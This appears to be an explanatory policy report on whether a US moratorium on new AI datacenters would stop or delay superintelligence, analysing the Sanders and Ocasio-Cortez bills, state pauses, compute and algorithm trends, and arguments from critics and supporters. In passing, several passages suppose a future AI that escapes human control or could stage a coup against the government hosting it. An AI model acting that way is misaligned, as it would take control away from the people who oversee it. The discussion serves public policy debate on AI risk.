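# Whether a domestic ban on new AI datacenters would stop superintelligence development

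## What a datacenter ban would cover, and what "stop" can mean

An AI datacenter is one or more buildings that house the chips companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence, along with the power supply, cooling and networking those chips need. A domestic datacenter ban is a law that halts construction of these sites within one country. Since late 2025, politicians in the United States have proposed such a ban for reasons that include electricity prices, water use, jobs, and the fear that AI companies will build superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that outperforms humans across essentially all intellectual tasks.

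Some critics of the proposal want superintelligence prohibited outright. They argue that developers could still reach it through better algorithms, existing datacenters or construction abroad, and that another country could develop it instead. The argument tends to conflate three questions: whether a ban would stop superintelligence, how long it would delay it, and whether it would make stronger measures easier or harder to pass. The United States is the main case because it has most of the world's AI hardware and the most developed proposal.

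### How the proposal reached Congress

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, called for a national moratorium in December 2025. By March he had been publicizing a planned bill for weeks, according to Portuondo and Davidson's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill* (2026). On March 25, 2026, he introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or the Sanders bill, which was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced H.R. 9442, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on June 24. It had nine original cosponsors and was referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Foreign Affairs.

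Neither bill advanced. On the day of the Senate introduction, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reported that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China". On July 1, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported little change. At the end of August, *US SB4214* (LegiScan, 2026) still listed Sanders as the only Senate sponsor, and *US HB9442* (LegiScan, 2026) showed no House action after the referral.

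Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was the most important convert. *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (Pallone's office, June 24, 2026) announced that he backed a moratorium until Congress finds a way to protect air, water and power bills. A month later he was threatening to pursue one if Democrats won the House, according to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026).

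Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, counted 41 local and state ballot measures on datacenters in 10 states. Voters approved restrictions in nearly all of them (MeriTalk, *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*). Sanders responded by posting "National data center moratorium now". Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in AI development from the first day of the new session, and Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed (Business Standard, *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*). On November 17, a group of sitting and newly elected House Democrats gathered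 outside the Capitol to urge passage of the bill (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

The bills are still far from passing. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027. Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump backs datacenter expansion, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, which is more than Democrats have in either. As of December 1, Lau and colleagues thought it was unclear what form any AI legislation would take.

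### What the Sanders bill would halt

The U.S. Senate text defines a site as an "artificial intelligence data center" if it meets either of two tests. The first is that the site serves "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". The second is based on hardware, regardless of use. It covers any site that has a maximum power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and either can deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack or cools its components with liquid. Dense racks and liquid cooling are typical of AI hardware and much less common among ordinary web servers, so an inspector can use the hardware test as a proxy for AI use without examining the software.

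Twenty megawatts is low for an AI datacenter. Daly says a typical one uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, which is roughly 120 megawatts at average American usage. A developer could not easily avoid the limit by dividing one campus into small lots, because connected sites under common control count as one. Small sites scattered across the country would avoid the physical test, and the ban would then cover them only if their use was "at scale", a phrase the drafters left undefined.

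Under the bill's central rule, the "construction or upgrading" of any AI datacenter, planned or already standing, "may not commence or proceed" from the day the bill becomes law. The word "proceed" means that builders would have to stop work at the many half-finished sites, and "upgrading" extends the ban to buildings already in operation. The bill does not define "upgrading", but its definition of a datacenter includes equipment and server racks, so the natural reading is that replacing old chips with faster ones counts. It is less clear whether an operator could replace a failed chip with a newer model, and a court might have to decide.

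Existing datacenters could keep running. The bill does not limit what companies train on existing hardware, how large a model they make, or how many researchers they employ. A separate section would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress enacts one or more laws that meet a list of conditions and that expressly terminate it:

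- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth.
- Any datacenter built or upgraded afterwards leaves consumers' electricity bills alone, does not harm the environment or worsen climate change, gets no government subsidy, creates union jobs, and gives affected communities the power to reject it.

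In *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, an opinion article against the bill, Lacalle (2026) argues that this amounts to an open-ended ban, because Congress would first have to agree on everything from labor policy to the meaning of safe AI. He is right that the conditions are demanding, but no Congress can bind a later one, and a majority that wanted construction to resume could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. How long the ban lasted would depend on who held power and what their voters were angry about, which for now is largely utility bills. At the November press conference, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke of costs, the grid, air and water, according to the Times Republican. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, is already offering Democrats a substitute that addresses electricity costs. In the memo that MeriTalk describes,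 it proposes that datacenter campuses drawing 100 megawatts or more pay the full added cost of their electricity.

Congress could meet every condition on the list, lift the moratorium, and still leave the development of superintelligence legal. In the bill's findings, Sanders cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He also cites the call by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The bill's operative sections contain no such prohibition, though a separate federal bill would provide one. The approval requirement applies to products "before those products are released", so it would not cover a superintelligent system that a company trained and used only internally.

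The monitoring provisions, as drafted, also focus on how datacenters affect their neighbors. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI datacenter and could use subpoenas and inspections to get the information. The required topics include water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and subsidies. They do not include the number and type of chips or what the operator uses them for, though the Secretary could add these because the list is a minimum.

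### The narrow ban and the state pauses

Many critics who argue that a ban would fail have in mind a narrower law than the Sanders bill, one that only forbids new sites. Under this narrow ban, builders can finish datacenters already under construction, operators can install each new generation of chips in existing ones, and hardware exports continue. Criticisms that hold for this narrow ban may not apply to the Sanders bill, especially those about upgrades and exports.

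States have moved faster than Congress. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused grid approvals for datacenters of 75 megawatts or more in August 2026 and environmental permits in September, according to Lacalle. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who then beat him, has promised to ban all datacenter approvals until the legislature passes protections. Texas accounts for 25 to 30 percent of planned US capacity, according to *Guardian* figures cited by Business Standard, so a long pause there would affect the national buildout. Oregon's governor has also halted state permits, according to Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*. Accounts of New York conflict. Common Dreams reported in October that Governor Kathy Hochul had announced a one-year moratorium after the legislature acted, but American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data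 center expansion* (2026), written after the midterms, reports that lawmakers are still considering a statewide ban.

A company blocked by one state's pause can apply in another state, which a national law would prevent. State pauses also tend to work by withholding approvals, so they do little to stop sites that already have them.

| May developers... | Narrow national ban | Sanders bill | Pause in one state |
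| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start a new site? | No | No | Yes, in other states |
| finish a half-built site? | Yes | No | Usually, if it has its permits |
| put new chips in an existing site? | Yes | No, on the natural reading | Usually |
| keep running existing sites? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| export AI hardware? | Yes | Only to countries with comparable laws | Yes |

Some federal bills are even narrower. Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon filed one in mid-November that would bar datacenters only on land that the Interior Department and the Forest Service manage, according to ProPublica's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*. The administration wants to use public land to get around state and local opposition. The bill would prevent that, but it would not restrict datacenters on private land.

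### What datacenters do for AI

All of these laws regulate buildings and megawatts. AI development depends on buildings and electricity only indirectly, through compute, which means either the computing work that goes into a system or the hardware that does the work. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP) and the speed of hardware in operations per second (FLOP/s). A megawatt doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of compute, because newer chips do more operations with the same electricity.

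AI companies use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well or succeeds at its practice tasks. Experiments are runs, mostly much smaller, in which researchers test ideas before and between the large training runs. Inference is running a finished model to do work for paying customers or the company's own staff. The same chips can mostly do all three, so an operator can move hardware between them without asking a planning authority.

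AI capability depends on algorithmic progress as well as hardware. Researchers keep finding better methods and better data, which let them reach the same capability with less compute. To measure both factors together, researchers use "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a chosen base year.

Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model this year, and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that its hardware and the efficiency of its methods each double every year. In two years it can use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and each operation achieves as much as four did before, so its effective compute is 16 × 10²⁶. If a ban holds its hardware flat, it can still use only 10²⁶ FLOP, but its methods improve by the same factor of four, so its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁶. That is a quarter of what it would have had without the ban, but still four times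 what it started with.

The example assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace with or without new hardware. That may be false, since researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which need compute.

### Three meanings of "stop"

People who say that a ban would or would not "stop" superintelligence may be making any of three claims.

The strongest sense of "stop" is permanent prevention, meaning nobody ever builds superintelligence. A ban on construction could achieve this only if it lasted indefinitely, if existing hardware never became sufficient, and if no other country developed superintelligence instead. The Sanders bill does not aim at this, and it contains the terms of its own repeal. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's office, states that the aim is to slow AI development so that democracy can catch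 up. Common Dreams likewise asks Democrats for a datacenter moratorium and, separately, for a ban on superintelligence.

A second meaning of "stop" is to delay superintelligence development by a stated time. This is the claim most worth arguing about, but it needs a specific length of delay and a baseline that includes the obstacles datacenters already face. By Lacalle's figures, local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of US projects in the first half of 2026, and the Texas pause came after that. The effect of a federal ban is only the delay it adds to what would happen anyway.

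The weakest claim is that a ban would raise the cost of developing superintelligence. Developers might have to build in worse places, outbid other users for existing capacity, or pay more for researchers who know how to use less compute. They would build the same system at about the same time but spend more money. Higher costs can delay development if investors lose patience, but they wouldn't necessarily delay companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars at a time.

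Which of these a ban would achieve depends on how much compute a superintelligence requires, which nobody knows because nobody has built one. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a millionth of the bill's 20-megawatt threshold, so human-level intelligence is possible on very little power. But that doesn't establish how much power a developer would need with the methods available in 2026 or 2030. It is also possible that no amount of compute would be enough without new ideas.

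Suppose superintelligence needs R times the effective compute that developers have today. If hardware grows by a factor h each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, developers reach that level in log R / (log h + log a) years. If hardware stops growing everywhere, they take log R / log a years. With the invented rates used earlier, where both factors equal 2, the wait goes from two years to four for R = 16, and from five years to ten for R = 1,024. If R is 1, because the hardware already installed is enough, the ban causes no delay. If algorithmic gains ran out after a total factor of 100, developers would still reach R = 16, but they could not reach R = 1,024 until hardware grew again.

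People who agree on every detail of the bill and every measured trend can still disagree about whether the ban would work, because they may differ on how much computing power superintelligence needs. A halt to construction should cause very little delay if today's datacenters are nearly sufficient, but years of delay if superintelligence needs a thousand times more computing power.

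## The argument that a ban leaves superintelligence reachable

Critics can argue that a construction ban wouldn't prevent superintelligence because developers could get around it. This argument doesn't require an estimate of how much compute superintelligence needs. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour make it at greatest length in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, a group that warns the public and policymakers about the risk of human extinction from AI. The paper probably dates from spring 2026, since it describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as recently announced. Leahy and Alfour want every country to prohibit superintelligence, and they oppose both a US datacenter ban and the deregulation of AI companies.

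### The routes around a ban

Leahy and Alfour argue that new datacenters are only a means to the AI companies' goal, which is superintelligence. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have said publicly that they are building it, and Anthropic talks of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Leahy and Alfour consider a euphemism for the same thing. After a ban, the companies would still have their goal, money and researchers, and they would look for the next best way to build superintelligence.

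The most obvious way to reach superintelligence under a ban is through better algorithms. Leahy and Alfour think algorithmic gains have mattered about as much as scaling, and they cite the falling cost of training a model equal to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Better algorithms also let existing datacenters run more powerful models, perhaps including superintelligence. Companies could also build datacenters abroad, in the United Arab Emirates or even China. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly once floated a bidding war among world powers. Even if a law could restrict US companies everywhere, foreign developers would remain free to continue, including Alibaba, which has named superintelligence as its goal. Leahy and Alfour don't claim that this list is complete.

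The argument concerns a narrow ban on new datacenters and does not address the Sanders bill's rule on upgrades or its export limits. The upgrade rule would make existing sites less useful, and the export limits would make it harder to build abroad, so the argument is weaker against the bill. It still has some force because neither provision covers algorithms, or the chips that other countries already own or make themselves.

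### What one open route proves

Developers need only one route to superintelligence, so a ban would stop them only by closing every route. If better algorithms were enough, for example, a ban would not stop superintelligence even if critics were wrong about construction abroad and about China.

Suppose, for illustration, that a ban has a 70 percent chance of closing each of the four routes, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that it closes all four is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent.

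The routes are less separate than this calculation assumes. Leahy and Alfour expect existing datacenters to become sufficient because algorithms improve, and under an effective ban the improved algorithms would run mostly on hardware already installed. It makes more sense to treat existing datacenters and better algorithms as a single route that needs both. With three routes at the same odds, the chance of closing them all rises to about 34 percent. Construction abroad and foreign development also overlap, since both need advanced chips outside the United States, and one export rule could hamper both.

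A route can also be open but slow. In the earlier invented example where R was 1,024, a worldwide halt in hardware growth left the algorithmic route open but postponed superintelligence by five years. Leahy and Alfour would be correct that such a halt had not stopped superintelligence, but a legislator might still want the five-year delay.

A critic therefore needs a second premise to get from "a ban would not stop superintelligence" to "a ban is not worth having". The premise could be that the delay would be too short to matter, or that the ban's drawbacks would be too great. Leahy and Alfour argue from the drawbacks and do not estimate the delay.

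### The disarmament premise

Leahy and Alfour call a US datacenter ban "unilateral disarmament". They distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", meaning the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing it. The precursors that concern them here are compute and the AI systems already in use.

Leahy and Alfour think a country should give up superintelligence even if no other country does. An uncontrollable system that could stage a coup would threaten the government that hosted it, so a country that abstained alone would lose nothing worth having. Precursors are different because they are useful. Leahy and Alfour point to AI in the Russo-Ukrainian war and the recent conflict between the United States and Iran, to Claude Mythos's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, and to AlphaFold, an AI system that has enabled breakthroughs in biology. A country that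 restricted its own precursors would become weaker than its rivals and could only hope that they would follow, and Leahy and Alfour see no reason why China would.

Leahy and Alfour would therefore make restrictions on precursors conditional, through an agreement that took effect only once enough countries had joined. Each country would monitor the others. Penalties might include export controls on countries that build datacenters above a certain level, and sanctions on those that automate too much of their economy. So Leahy and Alfour accept limits on datacenters but object to one country adopting them alone.

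The premise that a ban would disarm the United States is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies could easily get around it. If companies could easily redirect the blocked money and talent, American AI would not fall far behind, and the United States would give up little. A ban that left the country much weaker would probably do so by slowing American AI development.

Two readings reconcile the claims. American companies might continue at full speed in the Gulf, in which case the United States would lose control over the hardware without delaying superintelligence. Or the ban might slow American companies by a year or two, which could matter a great deal in a war but would not prevent superintelligence. On the second reading, the dispute is about how long the delay would last and whether it would justify the military and economic harm.

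The premise also depends on the belief that nobody could control a superintelligence. Someone who thinks its developers could control it will see a unilateral ban on superintelligence as a far greater act of disarmament than a halt to construction. It is also hard to define which systems count as precursors to superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many capabilities become unacceptable. If they set a low threshold to be safe, they would also prohibit systems that armies and businesses find useful, and the ban would start to have the drawback that Leahy and Alfour want to avoid.

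### Critics who fear a wasted effort

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously oppose the moratorium because they expect it to achieve little. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at Public Knowledge, shares many of Sanders's concerns. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she describes the moratorium as an indirect approach to AI safety, since it regulates buildings rather than AI itself. She contrasts this with nuclear nonproliferation, which has worked fairly well because weapons programs need rare materials and pass through chokepoints that governments can control. Datacenters need land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, but only the most advanced chips are easy to restrict. Purser accepts that a moratorium might slow growth at the margins, but she expects companies to build in friendlier places, where the United States would have less leverage over them.

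She also asks what Congress would do with the time it gained. She wants Congress to govern AI directly, for example by funding an AI safety institute with the power to require evaluations of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. She supports strong controls on chip exports, but she thinks the Sanders bill would waste American leverage by tying exports to labor and environmental rules that have little to do with safety. She thinks this leverage is already eroding because long-running controls push countries like China to develop their own chips.

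A freeze might also delay advanced AI by less time than the freeze itself lasts. Companies could spend it improving their methods on existing chips and securing power for future sites, then build quickly once it ended. Researchers call this a compute overhang, in which compute, or the means to buy and power it, builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump afterwards. A one-year freeze might delay the most advanced systems by only a few months, and regulators might find the jump harder to manage than steady growth. Less advanced developers could also use the freeze to catch up. Some of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so dangerous capabilities could become widely available during the freeze.

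Critics in this group would rather put their political effort into a verified treaty against superintelligence or direct regulation of AI models. Some also worry that the moratorium would make AI safety a partisan cause.

### Critics who want development to continue

Most of the bill's opponents in Washington worry mainly about losing to China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested renaming the bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act", according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to "a complete capitulation" to China, according to The Washington Times (2026). Senator Fetterman called it "China First" in a post that Fox News covered. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called the idea "idiocy" and predicted that China would "move quicker",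 according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026).

Lacalle explains how a ban might give China the lead. He accepts that the United States has far more compute than China, but he thinks that in a technology race, how fast a country adds compute matters more than how much it already has. China is constrained mainly by access to advanced chips, and the United States by electricity and politics. A moratorium would tighten the American constraints without affecting China's access to chips.

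These opponents disagree about how much a ban would slow AI. Koopman and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI". An opinion article in the Miami Herald argued instead that AI would keep growing under a moratorium, but American products would become less competitive. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat in the House, made both kinds of claim in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026). He argued that no amount of regulation will stop AI development and, in the next sentence, that slowing innovation will let China write the rules.

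Liccardo is consistent if he means that regulation can slow AI development without stopping it. But that position helps supporters of a ban who only want a delay. An opponent's prediction that the United States would fall far behind usually implies that its companies would develop AI more slowly.

### What the critics would do instead

These critics all reject a national halt to construction, and most warn that AI development would continue elsewhere. They disagree about what Congress should do instead, including whether it should restrict AI at all.

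Warner wants regulation without a moratorium. In July he introduced a package that would require safety tests before companies release AI models to the public, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers*. It would also set minimum federal standards for datacenters and create a fund for displaced workers. He would pay for the fund by limiting some datacenter tax breaks, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* (Omaar, 2026) similarly argues that if the moratorium bill's real purpose were safety, it would focus on evaluations, transparency and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail.

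A moratorium also has critics on the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls it a strategic blunder that would probably concentrate wealth further, and argues for democratic oversight of AI development.

Leahy and Alfour also fear Chinese gains, but they blame American AI companies for some of them. They say these companies publish key techniques, give rivals access to advanced systems, neglect security and train employees who later join Chinese firms. They conclude that the companies need tighter control, whereas Lacalle and Thierer want them to build faster.

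In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder and chief executive, argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. ControlAI argued in Persuasion, an online magazine, that governments can monitor superintelligence development because it currently takes an industrial effort, but that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Leahy and Alfour expect better algorithms to defeat a construction ban. Better algorithms could therefore also defeat the treaty they prefer, if countries took too long to agree on it.

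Sanders now proposes to ban superintelligence as well as new datacenters. On September 3, he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The objection that a datacenter ban doesn't target superintelligence therefore has less force against him. By Leahy and Alfour's reasoning, the United States should adopt the permanent prohibition even if no other country does. The pause is harder for them to accept because it would restrict a precursor to superintelligence before other countries had agreed to do the same.

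The pro-development side opposes even the prohibition on superintelligence. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a 2026 statement, citing medicine, research and lower costs for families. TechRadar reported that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, with penalties that include breaking up companies and imprisoning executives. ControlAI and ITIF both oppose stopping datacenter construction in the United States alone, but they disagree about whether to prohibit superintelligence.

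## The argument that a ban would slow development enough to matter

Most supporters of a datacenter ban argue that it would slow AI development, not that it would prevent superintelligence. They say Congress and researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer. If they are right, a ban could be worth having even if developers could eventually get around it.

### A pause to let Congress catch up

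When Sanders first called for a halt to datacenter construction, he cited AI's effects on jobs and on children's development, according to Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. He raised superintelligence two months later, in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, where he cited experts who fear that AI could soon become smarter than humans and escape their control. He also wrote that environmental harm was not the only reason for a moratorium, and that he expected AI to eliminate tens of millions of jobs.

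Bernie Sanders's main argument is that AI is moving faster than Congress, which he called "totally unprepared" in remarks quoted in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. A temporary ban would give the government time to write safeguards, and construction would resume once they were law. His office calls this "a reasonable pause".

Sanders also argues that AI leaders have asked for a pause themselves. In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter that called on AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The Sanders bill would stop datacenter construction but not training, so the letter supports his aim more than his method.

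### Why a delay could be worth having

People can value a delay even if they think someone will eventually build superintelligence. If superintelligence is going to kill everyone, each year of delay gives people another year of life, just as a remission gives more time to a patient with an incurable illness.

A delay is worth more if it also makes the outcome safer. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes this case in an essay on "capability restraint", his term for deliberately slowing or limiting AI development. He argues that researchers need time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI systems won't destroy humanity. AI systems may do much of that research, but they will need time too. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference.

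Delay could also lead to deaths, because a safe superintelligence might cure diseases. Suppose superintelligence has a 15 percent chance of killing everyone, the middle of Hinton's range, and that a safe one would immediately end all death, an assumption very generous to the case against delay. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would result in about 51 million more deaths on average (85 percent of 60 million). With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives overall if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.64 percentage points, from 15 percent to below roughly 14.4 percent.

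A year's delay wouldn't automatically produce even that small reduction. The result depends on what researchers and governments do with the year, and on whether a more reckless developer takes the lead in the meantime. Carlsmith worries about losing the lead in this way, and also that badly designed restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed a much longer delay. It wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

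### If every country stopped building

Supporters also argue that a construction halt would work if every country adopted it. Superintelligence development would slow a great deal, and governments willing to halt construction would probably add further limits.

Carlsmith uses a simple model to explain why countries might cooperate. Two countries can each rush to build superintelligence or go slowly. If yours builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50 percent, and if your rival does, it is 60 percent. If both go slowly, the eventual risk is 10 percent. When your rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too, because winning lowers the risk and leaves you in charge if humanity survives. But when your rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50.

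Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each will settle for a hare if he expects the others to leave. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt because neither country wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. Carlsmith warns that the model fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, since it would race whatever the other did.

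The model supports a joint halt much better than an American one. If the United States stopped and its rival kept rushing, the rival would build superintelligence first, and the risk in the model would be 60 percent. This is close to Leahy and Alfour's objection that a unilateral ban relies on a "leap of faith". However, a construction halt would not take the United States out of the race immediately, because the country would keep its existing datacenters. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a country or company that is ahead slows down to spend more time on safety, which it can do only until its rivals catch up.

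Sanders's office says the bill's export limits would "stop a global race". But under the export rule in the U.S. Senate text, a country would qualify only if it had laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. It would not have to stop building datacenters, and stopping would not be enough to qualify. Countries that can make their own chips would also have less reason to comply.

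*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, instead proposes that the United States and China agree directly to limit how many gigawatts of datacenters each can add. It argues that even such a crude limit would cause significant delay, because recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, depends on huge additions of capacity.

### How a halt could slow algorithms too

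Leahy and Alfour expect companies that can't build datacenters to put the money into better algorithms. Supporters of a ban reply that algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if compute stops growing, they can test fewer ideas than they otherwise would. Some methods also show their full advantage only in large training runs, and researchers may never find these without more compute.

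In the earlier invented example, where superintelligence needed 16 times today's effective compute, a worldwide halt in hardware growth increased the development time from two years to four. The example assumed that algorithms would keep improving as fast as before. If half of algorithmic progress comes from growing compute, algorithmic efficiency would rise by a factor of only about 1.4 a year (the square root of 2) after the halt, and developers would need eight years.

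The example exaggerates the early effect. Researchers would keep the chips they had when the halt began, so at first they would lose only the additional chips they had expected that year. This shortfall would grow over time. A halt would also do less if it started later, when companies already had far more hardware.

A shortage of chips might push researchers to look harder for efficient methods, because they could no longer solve some problems by using more chips. Supporters doubt that this would make up for the lost experiments, because companies already have strong reasons to improve their algorithms. They also think a halt would slow most rival approaches to AI, since nearly anything that runs on a computer benefits from cheap chips.

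### Datacenters are easy to find

A large datacenter is hard to hide. The biggest can use as much electricity as 2 million households, according to *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) by the environmental group Food & Water Watch. The group counts over 500 hyperscale sites in the United States and expects another 280 by 2028. Inspectors could visit every site. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could also demand written answers and make future permits depend on compliance. A limit on algorithms would be harder to enforce, because officials would have to know what researchers were writing on their computers.

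The ban on upgrades would be harder to enforce than the ban on construction, because new buildings are visible from outside, while inspectors would have to go inside existing ones to find new chips.

The bill is also easy to enforce partly because it covers so much. Purser points out in Asterisk that large business and cloud datacenters can exceed the power limits in the bill's hardware test. AI made up only about a quarter of datacenter work in 2025. A narrower definition would spare more ordinary computing, but inspectors might then have to determine what each site was used for.

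Local bans are easier to escape than a national one. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water.

### Who supports a ban, and why

Most organized support for a ban comes from groups with concerns other than superintelligence. Food & Water Watch first called for a national moratorium in October 2025, and its policy director, Mitch Jones, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people mostly dismissed the idea "out of hand". A year later, more than 500 organizations had joined the call, according to Common Dreams.

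Food & Water Watch bases its case mainly on energy, water and money. It blames datacenters for some of the rise in residential electricity prices, which went up 31 percent from 2020 to 2025 after rising 4 percent in the previous five years. It expects cooling for AI servers to use as much as 720 billion gallons of water a year by 2028, and it fears that taxpayers will have to bail out the industry if an investment bubble bursts. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that AI will probably lead to the end of the world, but its case depends little on that claim.

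The AI Now Institute also bases its argument on local harms. It wants a time-limited moratorium so that states, local governments and utility commissions can pass protections. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) treats a moratorium as leverage for democratic control of AI.

AI professor David Krueger's nonprofit, Evitable, aims to end the race to build superintelligence. Krueger sees a construction ban as one part of a much larger international halt. According to AllMind's summary of *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can*, he calls for restricting datacenter construction, for international agreements, and for an end to the production of advanced AI chips. He thinks stopping chip production would be the most robust way to end the race, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, and he looks to the United States and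 China to enforce the limits.

People who support a ban for different reasons might want it to end at different times. Someone who objects to high electricity bills could accept new datacenters once their owners paid for the power, while someone who fears extinction would want the ban to continue. Polling doesn't show how many voters are in each group. In a September Quinnipiac poll that Common Dreams cites, 55 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats opposed new datacenters in their communities, and 79 percent of all voters put AI safety ahead of innovation. A person can hold both views without wanting a national ban.

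### What the extra time would be for

Supporters reply to Leahy and Alfour that hardly any safety measure closes every route. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, but the treaty was still worth having if it stopped some countries from getting the bomb or delayed them. They think a datacenter ban should likewise be judged by how much it delays and reduces the danger.

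That reply works only if the delay is long enough to use and somebody has a plan for using it. If a new regulator needed three years to write its rules and the ban delayed superintelligence by one, the rules could still come too late. The delay might not help safety research much either. A construction ban would make chips scarcer, and companies would decide how many to use for safety research and how many for better products, because the Sanders bill doesn't reserve any for safety.

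Critics doubt that there is a plan for using a pause. Koopman and Frazier's *The problem with pausing data centers* argues that limiting compute "doesn't buy time for safety" and only "rations progress through politics". The Jacobin critic of moratoriums thinks blocking datacenters won't create democratic oversight. Congress has had years to regulate AI, and a pause in construction wouldn't by itself make its members agree.

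Supporters who see the ban as leverage argue that it would give AI companies a reason to accept safety laws. Companies can now keep building datacenters while Congress does nothing. Under a moratorium, they would need Congress to act before they could build again. However, they would also have a reason to lobby for simple repeal, which would burden them less than safety laws.

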